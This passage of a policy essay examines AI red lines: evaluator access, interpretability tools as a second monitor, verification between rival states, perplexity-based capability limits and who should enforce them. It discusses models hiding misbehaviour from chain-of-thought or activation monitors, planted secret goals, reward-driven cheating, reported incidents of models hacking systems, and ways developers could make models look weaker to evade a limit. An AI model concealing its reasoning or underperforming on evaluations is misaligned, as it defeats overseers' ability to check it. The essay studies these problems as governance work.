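For a red line, limits on what evaluators may see are worse than limits on what they may publish. The public can reasonably rely on METR's verdict about evidence that METR has read but must keep secret, much as investors rely on auditors who have seen a company's private accounts. Nobody can rely on a verdict about training records that the evaluator never saw. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is an exception, because it hides the verdict as well as the evidence. Under this ban, if a model's reasoning became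 unreadable months before release, Transluce could tell the board's committee but not the public.

Keeping evaluators independent is another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR and Transluce are non-profits, but Accenture makes its money partly by helping businesses adopt AI. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Both arrangements may improve safety, but neither is a good model for an inspectorate. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors.

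Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme as a voluntary step with credible partners but insists that it does not meet Altman's promise. That assessment seems fair, as the programme currently resembles an AAL-1 audit in length, with some of the access of AAL-2. Anthropic's arrangement appears to go further, but METR's presence there still depends on the company's consent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes putting embedded evaluators into law.

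### Translating a model's internal activity

Embedded evaluators could also use tools that do not depend on what a model writes. As a model works, long lists of numbers pass between its layers. Researchers can train a second model to turn those numbers into words, such as "suspects that this task is a test". This could reveal a plan that never appears in the chain of thought, and in principle it would work on a looped transformer too.

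Goodfire will examine models' internals as part of OpenAI's programme. According to the plan Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's researchers will mainly help monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment, and will publish what they learn as the work continues. Their findings may show how useful this analysis is on a frontier model, but an inspector would still need to measure how much misbehaviour it catches.

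Even an unreliable tool could be valuable as a second check. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 10 per cent of sabotage, and one that reads internal activity misses 30 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 3 per cent of sabotage will get past both, but if the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, adding it catches no more sabotage. Using two monitors also raises the number of false alarms. With unrelated false-alarm rates of 2 and 5 per cent, about 6.9 per cent of innocent runs would set off at least one. Inspectors would therefore have to test the pair together, especially on models that are trying to hide something.

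A translation can also be fluent and wrong. Nobody fully knows what the numbers mean, so researchers cannot check the description against the truth, which is the same problem they face with faithfulness. They can instead train a model to have a secret goal and see whether the tool finds it. Success would be encouraging, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerged during ordinary training.

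A tool of this kind should therefore serve only as a second check until it catches at least as much misbehaviour as chain-of-thought monitoring in the same tests, which is also the condition for lifting the limit on latent reasoning. Inspectors would need access to the model's internals, which companies guard more closely than its text. If developers rewarded models for internal activity that looked innocent, the models might learn to hide misbehaviour from the translator, so a ban on rewarding the chain of thought should cover this too.

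### Checks between rival states

American inspectors can work inside American companies under confidentiality agreements. Chinese inspectors probably could not, nor would Chinese laboratories be likely to admit American ones. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", but warns that verifying their compliance will be hard. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it would depend on each side reporting honestly.

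Some checks would not require either side to hand over its model. A developer can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. A foreign inspector could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that the deployed model is identical to the one tested. Chips can also produce signed records of the software they have run, a technique called hardware attestation.

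The two states could also test a model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. One side would load the model, the other would load its private tests, and the enclave would release only the score. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of this kind involving Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and software from OpenMined, which used only small systems that were not in commercial use. In principle, the same method could check a limit on designs, using an agreed program that reads the model's code and reports only whether the model complies.

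Neither side would trust these checks unless it also trusted the chips. A government might suspect that the country that designed the chips had built in a backdoor to falsify the records or steal the model. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying cooperation between the United States and China might require an AAL-4 audit. Such an audit would include taking sample chips apart to look for tampering, as well as surprise inspections, several independent teams, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing power.

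A ban on rewarding the chain of thought would be the hardest form of the rule to verify. Inspectors would need to see how each country trained its models, including any trained at a secret site, and they could not use an enclave to check a data centre they do not suspect exists. Checking internal logs would be almost as difficult, since they might contain military work. Even showing the other side a model's chains of thought could give away part of the model, because rivals can train on them.

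Models whose weights anyone can download are easier to verify. Foreign inspectors can examine the model's architecture, read its full reasoning and run as many tests as they like without permission. They still cannot see how the developer trained it, or whether the developer keeps a more capable and less readable model for itself.

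## Can a limit on general capability serve as the red line?

A rule about readable reasoning lets developers build more capable models as long as monitors can still follow the models' reasoning. A limit on general capability would instead make developers stop at an agreed level until monitoring improved. Such a limit needs a number that tracks general ability. Lawmakers have so far relied on the amount of computation used in training, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity.

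### Training computation

A common estimate of the arithmetic in a pretraining run is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens of training text.

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for systemic risk but below the American reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, which lapsed in January 2025 when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that set it.

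In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used far fewer, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The American threshold would therefore have missed most of a leading company's new models. Anthropic did not say how far below 10<sup>26</sup> each model was, so the EU's threshold may still cover many of them.

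A fixed limit on training computation goes out of date because developers learn to do more with the same amount. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public data and published methods of different years from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training techniques cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a result that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2019 would have taken about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2025, and a regulator would have had to cut the limit by almost half every year to keep pace. The experiments used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, one ten-millionth of 10<sup>26</sup>, so the gains at the frontier could be quite different.

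### What perplexity measures

A pretrained model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these into a score. Take a text the model has not seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)/N, and perplexity = e<sup>L</sup>.

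L is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. If a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to three successive tokens, its loss is (0.105 + 0.693 + 1.609)/3 = 0.80 and its perplexity is 2.2. This means that its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from learning to compress a very large body of data. Predicting a text and compressing it are equivalent, because the better a program predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. At a loss of 0.99, 1,000 tokens take about 1,430 bits to store, and at 0.76 they take about 1,100. If Pachocki is right, the loss measures the intelligence that every later skill draws on, including skills nobody has thought to test.

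Perplexity also has practical advantages. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It is probably harder for a model to manipulate than a test of hacking or biology, since the score comes directly from the model's probabilities, before reinforcement learning has taught it to pursue goals. Perplexity is also linked to the danger that most worries Pachocki, because models with lower perplexity tend to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

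### OpenAI's scores

With the proposal, OpenAI published the scores of 13 models for the first time. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of Pachocki's figures. The table adds GPT-4.5, whose score appears in Kaplan's reply, and converts each loss into a perplexity.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
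| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Pachocki's window for the next "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Pachocki chose the window by extrapolating from recent progress, and admits to not knowing what the new capabilities will be. The window is a forecast of where surprises may come, not a proposed limit. It includes a perplexity of 2, which corresponds to a loss of 0.693, and such a round number might appeal to negotiators for the reasons Schelling gave. But nothing special is known to happen there, and the same model would have a different perplexity if OpenAI divided its text into tokens differently.

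How soon OpenAI will reach the window depends on which part of the loss curve one extrapolates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer pace, a model starting from 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 in just over six. The same progress would take about three years at the older pace.

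The acceleration may partly be a one-off. A commenter on *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model known as Spud then delivered the results of two years of research all at once, around March 2026. If that explains most of the drop, the pace should slow once the backlog of research is used up. But Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them.

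The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI scored every model on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that this could distort the curve, since newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks distortion is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer produced 5 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.86 on the old scale, and the flat middle of the curve would hide real progress.

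Another reason for caution, offered by METR, is that the acceleration shows up in perplexity but not in two indices of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model could become much better at predicting one token without improving as much at long tasks. METR presented this hypothesis in a tentative note that had received less review than its usual research.

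### The proposed common limits

Pachocki mainly asks developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to commit not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Once developers reached the milestone, they would agree on the next limit. Pachocki also wants shared norms for evaluating models inside the window and for challenging their safety cases, in place by the time anyone first uses such a model.

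A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the idea more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises their two principles. The first is that limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people should loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

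Perplexity fits the second principle better than the first. Even fairly small language models predict the next token better than people do, so human performance doesn't help in deciding where to set a limit "relative to people" on perplexity. Someone would have to base the limit on what models with each score can do, which becomes clear only after a developer has built one.

The proposal includes a property to limit, a partly specified test and an outline of the condition for lifting the limit. But Altman and Brockman gave no value for the first limit, did not say who would check compliance, and named no consequence for a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh on Pachocki's version, which would stop a developer at a fixed point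 until a stated milestone. But it is a reasonable concern about a limit that loosens whenever safeguards improve, because the companies that want to proceed may also decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The milestone for resuming must be defined as precisely as the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Researchers could at least test a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, using the same comparison that would decide whether to lift a limit on latent reasoning. Passing such a test would not prove that a more capable model was safe, but it would restore a way to monitor models that OpenAI believes it is losing.

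### Comparing two companies' scores

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000-byte passage. Their tokenizers divide it differently.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 1.87 |
| Total loss | 250 × 0.80 = 200 | 320 × 0.625 = 200 |
| Loss per byte | 200/1,000 = 0.20 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |

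The models compress the passage equally well, but if the rule forbade a loss below 0.70 per token, Company A could continue while Company B would have to stop. In practice, as David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models much nearer to any limit. A per-token limit would also reward a company for switching to longer tokens, which raise the loss per token without changing the model's ability.

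The remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which is the same for everyone:

loss per byte = (tokens × loss per token)/bytes.

A limit of 0.70 per token for Company A equals 0.175 per byte, which is about 0.55 per token for Company B. OpenAI's Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right about the arithmetic, but Manheim's complaint was partly that it is bad manners for a company that wants a common rule to leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

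Differences in test data are harder to correct. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and one codebase may be more repetitive than the other. The same model might have a loss of 0.20 per byte on the first and 0.26 on the second, and readers couldn't tell from the published figures that both came from the same model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

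A neutral body could solve this by testing every model on the same text, written after all of them had finished training. Different training data would still complicate the comparison, because a model trained on more code predicts code better. For this reason, Patel and Han chose not to compare their models by loss on a fixed dataset. But in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov measured perplexity on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous writing) and found that the results correlated strongly. The correlation was sometimes weaker on individual datasets, which is a reason to use a broad mixture instead of one company's codebase.

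Until there is a shared test, each company could promise that its loss would fall no more than, say, 10 per cent below the lowest it had achieved by an agreed date. Each company could measure this on its private data, and the percentage would be the same whether loss was calculated per token or per byte, as long as the tokenizer did not change. The drawback is that the company ahead on the agreed date would stay ahead.

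### What the score leaves out

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve and listing three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Kaplan writes that a complete system for pacing development would need to mitigate these drawbacks. This is milder than the account in Faisal's article, which presents Kaplan as concluding that the limit would not work. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

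The most serious drawback is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, with each model's score on AECI, an index of general capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o1, capability rose by 15.5 points with no change in loss. A rule forbidding a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Capability rose less across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140, but their losses were also almost equal.

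GPT-4.5 may have been the better base model, and it might have beaten o3 with as much reinforcement learning. That would support using loss to predict what a model could become, but not to measure what it can do now. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the company turned chatbots into reasoning models. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have missed nearly all of that progress. This also weakens Pachocki's claim that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression.

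### Raising the score without weakening the model

A developer subject to a minimum perplexity would want its model to look worse than it is. That is easier than making a model look better, which is the usual way to cheat on a benchmark. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it can be as capable as its developer likes.

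A less obvious trick would be to blur the predictions. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.68, but its developer reports probabilities that are 90 per cent the model's own and 10 per cent spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. Nearly every correct token then loses about a tenth of its probability, which adds about −ln 0.9 = 0.105 to the loss, and the model scores around 0.78. The blur doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, and the developer can remove it after the test. An inspector with access to the weights could undo the blur by adjusting the output probabilities to give the lowest possible loss before recording the score.

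Kaplan warns that a developer can also change the measured loss by reorganising training or reformatting the evaluation. For example, a company could leave its best code and mathematics out of pretraining, report the loss, and then teach them in a later stage. The rule would have to specify which saved version of the model counts, and companies would adapt their training to that definition.

Stein-Perlman thinks it would surely be easy to raise perplexity while barely damaging the capabilities a developer cares about. Manheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though a developer could trivially game it by sabotaging the model's score on a known dataset. Both can be right, because a secret and varied test would prevent such crude tricks, but a developer could still evade any test of the pretrained model by moving some of the training to a later stage.

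### How much would a perplexity limit slow progress?

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies limited in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever scores well, which can include cheating. Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI meant to allow unlimited post-training, and Manheim agreed that a limit on pretraining alone was fundamentally insufficient.

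Ivanov estimated how much progress would escape such a limit. The study took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's capability index to a straight-line formula:

capability = a constant + (an effect of loss per byte) + 6.9 × years.

The last term, the progress that continues when loss stays the same, was 6.9 points a year. This is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved in total, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. On these figures, developers under a perplexity limit would need nearly four years to make two years' worth of ordinary progress.

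Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could achieve, since companies unable to improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. The figure also may not apply to closed models. OpenAI gained 22 points on a different index in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, at almost the same loss. The invention of reasoning models was an unusual leap, but it shows how fast capability can grow without better pretraining.

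Halving the pace of capability growth could still be valuable, and Ivanov suggests it might even be the right amount to slow down. But Pachocki's limit is supposed to hold until monitoring catches up, and a minimum perplexity would not be a red line in that sense, because capability would keep rising in the meantime, only more slowly.

The limit would also let research continue. Stein-Perlman points out that companies would keep accumulating better algorithms while they held back the models that could use them. When the limit lifted, capability might jump by several years' progress. If China stole the unused research in the meantime, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. Manheim would prefer to start by halting all training until there are agreed rules. That would remove the loophole for post-training, but companies would have to accept far more than Pachocki asked of them.

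Supporters mostly defend perplexity as a useful part of a larger system. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and urged other companies to publish theirs. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus was unsure it was exactly the right metric for pacing, but thought it much better than computation alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects those gains.

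### Other ways to hold back the frontier

The main alternatives restrain different parts of development, so they leave different loopholes.

| Limit | What it restrains | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum perplexity | Pretraining | Companies rely on reinforcement learning or make their models look worse |
| Several measures together | Whatever the measures cover | Weak rules for combining them, or tests that go out of date |
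| Cap on computing power | Training and experiments | Better algorithms do more with the same chips |
| Delay before deployment | Release, and internal use if the rule covers it | The company keeps using its newest model to build the next |
| Limit on AI-driven research | The speed at which AI improves AI | Nobody agrees on how much of the work AI did |

Kaplan proposes using several measures together. According to oaoage, they would cover general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic is willing to share data with OpenAI and others. Using them together would close the loophole for reinforcement learning, provided the rule specifies how to combine the results. Suppose a model may not have a loss below 0.88 or a capability index above 145. Stopping any model that breaks either limit would catch both GPT-4.5 and o3, while stopping only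 models that break both limits would catch neither. But stopping models for breaking any one limit also causes more false alarms. If three independent measures each stop a harmless model 5 per cent of the time, at least one will do so about 14 per cent of the time.

Stein-Perlman's first choice is a cap on computing power. A cap on each training run would have the weaknesses of the thresholds in existing law. A cap on all the computing power a company uses for research would also cover reinforcement learning and the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a company could not avoid it by shifting computing power from pretraining to those uses. Inspectors could check it by counting chips, without judging how capable a model is. But algorithms would still improve. At the rate Patel and Han's figures imply, the same chips would do twice as much useful training about every 13 months, and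 the cap would have to shrink to compensate. Companies could also secretly move chips from serving customers to research.

A delay before deployment, Stein-Perlman's second choice, gives evaluators time to test a model and everyone else time to prepare for it. If a company finished a new generation every two months but had to wait six months before releasing it, the public would always be about three generations behind. The company could still use its newest model immediately to help build the next one, so a delay would do little to slow self-improvement unless it also covered internal use. A gap between internal and public models already exists. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's chart includes unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is well ahead of the company's best public model. A delay would also keep new models from people who need them for defence,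 such as engineers fixing security flaws.

Dario Amodei's version targets that feedback directly. In the November essay, Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but wants AI legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that drive the development of their own successors. One way to write such a limit would be to cap the share of research that AI does. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *k* times faster, while people do the rest at their old pace, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

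1/((1 − f) + f/k).

Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − f), because the company would still have to wait for its people. A cap on f of 50 per cent would hold research to at most twice its old speed, and a cap of 80 per cent to at most five times, the pace at which OpenAI's framework calls for a halt. At 100 per cent, the only limit in the formula is the speed of the AI.

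The calculation simplifies real research by assuming that tasks happen one after another and that people and AI divide a fixed amount of work. AI might write nearly all of a company's code while people still choose every experiment. The company could then report AI's share of the work as 90 per cent if it counted lines of code, or 20 per cent if it counted decisions. It could also have an employee approve each of the AI's choices without reading them and count those decisions as human. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a starting point by proposing measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The measure of oversight matters as much as AI's share of the work because it could show whether the people counted in the calculation actually slow the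 research.

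## Who should set the line, and who can enforce it?

OpenAI's proposal for common limits did not settle who would choose the numbers or what would happen to a company that exceeded them. Choosing a number involves a value judgement about how much risk the public should bear, and a measurement of whether a particular model exceeds that level. In the invented example of the ten groups of attackers, a vote could not establish how much a model raised each group's chance of success. Biologists might be able to estimate that, but their expertise could not show that 0.02 extra attacks a year was the right tolerance.

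In practice, testing whether a model meets a limit involves value judgments. Suppose a legislature decides that a model may fail on no more than one task in 1,000, and leaves the test to engineers. To be 95 per cent confident that the model meets the limit, the engineers must see it complete 2,995 tasks without a failure. To be 99 per cent confident, they must see it complete 4,603. A model that fails slightly more often than the limit allows would pass the shorter test about one time in 20 and the longer one about one time in 100. Even if the engineers chose the confidence level by statistical convention, they would be deciding how often an unsafe model reaches the public. Whoever sets the tolerance should therefore set the confidence level too.

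### Who should choose?

Developers know their own models best because they see them months before anyone else does and hold the training records and internal logs. But they also lose money whenever a limit stops a release. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to match a rival's riskier release, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Neither needed an outsider's consent. Even Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Developers should supply evidence and point out faults in tests, but they should not decide how much risk everyone else accepts.

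Legislators have a better claim to make that decision, because they answer to the people who bear the risk and can compel companies to obey. But they are slow. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. If the trend that Patel and Han measured continued, a given amount of training computation would by then achieve about 2.7 times as much as when the law passed. A fixed threshold in a statute can therefore become outdated. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, so they may not count as frontier models in Anthropic's home state.

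A technical body can rewrite a test much faster. The American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new government testing agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The body needs staff and authority as well as expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose five companies each submit a model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and an evaluation team needs six weeks per model. Two teams could finish about 17 a year, leaving 13 to be released without a completed evaluation. The framework also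 relied on private assessors, a profession that barely exists. The Institute observed that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent.

An expert body also needs to work in public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House would share its framework for vetting frontier models only with a select group of companies. The next month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent President Trump a coalition letter asking for its release. The limit can be public even if test questions have to stay secret. A secret limit lacks the predictability that Kaplow saw as the main attraction of rules, at least for companies outside the group. Voters also cannot object to the level of risk a limit allows if they don't know what that level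 is.

International agreement is the only one of these routes that could bind rival states, but it is also the slowest. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests how to limit the problems this slowness causes. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and separate lists name particular chemicals for inspectors to track. The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in the English city of Salisbury was not on any list, but the general ban already covered it. Member states added the Novichoks to the strictest list the following year. A treaty on AI could likewise state a broad prohibition and keep its tests in an annex that a technical body updates, much as Segerie suggested. Governments would still need to agree on the tolerance.

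### Changing the limit without abandoning it

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group of academics, argued that thresholds must be adaptable, so that lawmakers can change the number and, if necessary, replace the measure. The 10<sup>26</sup> figure is a good example of why. Manheim, however, warned that if nobody enforces a line, people redraw it each time a model crosses it. Both are right, because an outdated test needs replacing, but a company that has just failed a test has an incentive to call it outdated even if it isn't.

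A technical update and a change in tolerance can look identical from outside. Suppose a body replaces an old hacking test, which had a limit of 60 points, with a new one. It could first run both tests on the same ten models. If the old limit stopped three of them, the new limit should stop the same three, unless the body can show that the old test misjudged one. If the new limit stops only one, the supposed technical update has loosened the tolerance, which is a decision for the legislature.

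A fair procedure would therefore require the body to make this comparison and publish it. It would also fix review dates, perhaps once a year, so that nobody could call a review because a particular model was at risk of breaching a limit. Outside researchers and the public should be able to propose changes, since developers will mostly propose looser limits. Because some harm is irreversible, tightening a limit should be easier than loosening one. The body might tighten a limit overnight in an emergency, with the change expiring after six months unless the legislature confirmed it. It could loosen a limit only at a scheduled review, with published reasons, and only for models whose training had not yet begun.

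SB 53 contains parts of such a procedure. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. But the developer does not need anyone's approval for the change, and it may publish the justification after the change has taken effect.

### What the existing rules forbid

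The table compares the main instruments, with Amodei's proposal in the last row.

| Instrument | What it forbids or requires | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Requires internal controls, an internal check on them, an outside audit and board oversight | The company, and an auditor it chooses | Reputation only |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Require published safety frameworks and incident reports; Illinois adds annual audits from 2028 | State officials, and in Illinois independent auditors | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
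| EU AI Act | Forbids certain uses; requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities for uses | For model duties, up to 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
| EU code of practice | Signatories may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable | The AI Office | No separate fine, but the company may lose its easiest way of showing that it obeys the Act |
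| California's suit against OpenAI | Nothing yet; an injunction could forbid unsafe testing | A state court | Civil penalties and court orders |
| Amodei's proposed law | Would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use | Government agencies or testers they license | A blocked model |

No American instrument now in force bans a frontier model outright because of what it can do. The state laws require developers to disclose information and follow set procedures, while the Accord calls for procedures but is not legally binding. The EU Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and lets the Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. The Act therefore comes closest to an enforceable red line on models, though it does not specify in advance which capability would trigger such an order.

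### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives reports from all three.

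One clause comes close to a red line on behaviour by saying that companies are to prevent their models from hacking or getting into computer systems in ways nobody intended. This is clearer than most of the Beijing lines. But Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents roughly like this before they signed, and the Accord sets no consequences for future ones. The Accord also names no capability that would stop a model. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

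The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows both readings because it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually follow. Its most useful part may be the outside audit, which gave the industry a shared reason to admit evaluators.

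### State laws

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it bars them from retaliating against staff who raise concerns. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 and in force from the start of 2027, will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

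New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban.

The California law turns some voluntary promises into legal ones, because the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A company that has written "we will halt development" risks a penalty if it continues. The drawback is that vaguer promises carry less legal risk, since a company that says it "may consider" a halt can hardly break that promise. SaferAI found such phrases in most frameworks even before the law took effect. A legislature could close this gap by requiring every framework to state at least one condition under which the company will stop.

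The fines are also small. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. If releasing a model a month early would earn it $1 billion, a $1 million fine would leave it $999 million better off, even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum EU fine for such a company would be $1.5 billion, which would deter it only if the chance of paying it were above two thirds. An order to withdraw the model does not have to outweigh the profit, because it cuts the profit off.

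### The EU's Act and code

The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out concrete steps for meeting the Act's duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that sign promise to define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and to continue developing or selling a model only if its risk is within that level. This promise is a conditional red line backed by a regulator. But each company writes its own criteria, so the AI Office can more easily punish a company for ignoring its limit than for choosing a lax one.

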